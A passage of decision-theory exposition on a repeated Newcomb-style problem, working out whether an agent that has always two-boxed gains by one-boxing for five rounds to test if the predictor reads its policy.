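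An agent that will play many rounds can also test whether the predictor is reading its policy. Suppose the agent has always two-boxed, has found the box full in a tenth of the rounds, and assigns a probability of only 0.01 to the predictor reading its policy. That probability is too low to justify one-boxing forever. But if the agent one-boxes for five rounds and the box is usually full, it has strong evidence that the predictor is reading its policy. The test costs 5 if the box is filled at random. If the predictor does respond to the policy, the agent gains 7 in each later round, so the expected gain from the test over 1,000 rounds is about 70 before subtracting its cost.
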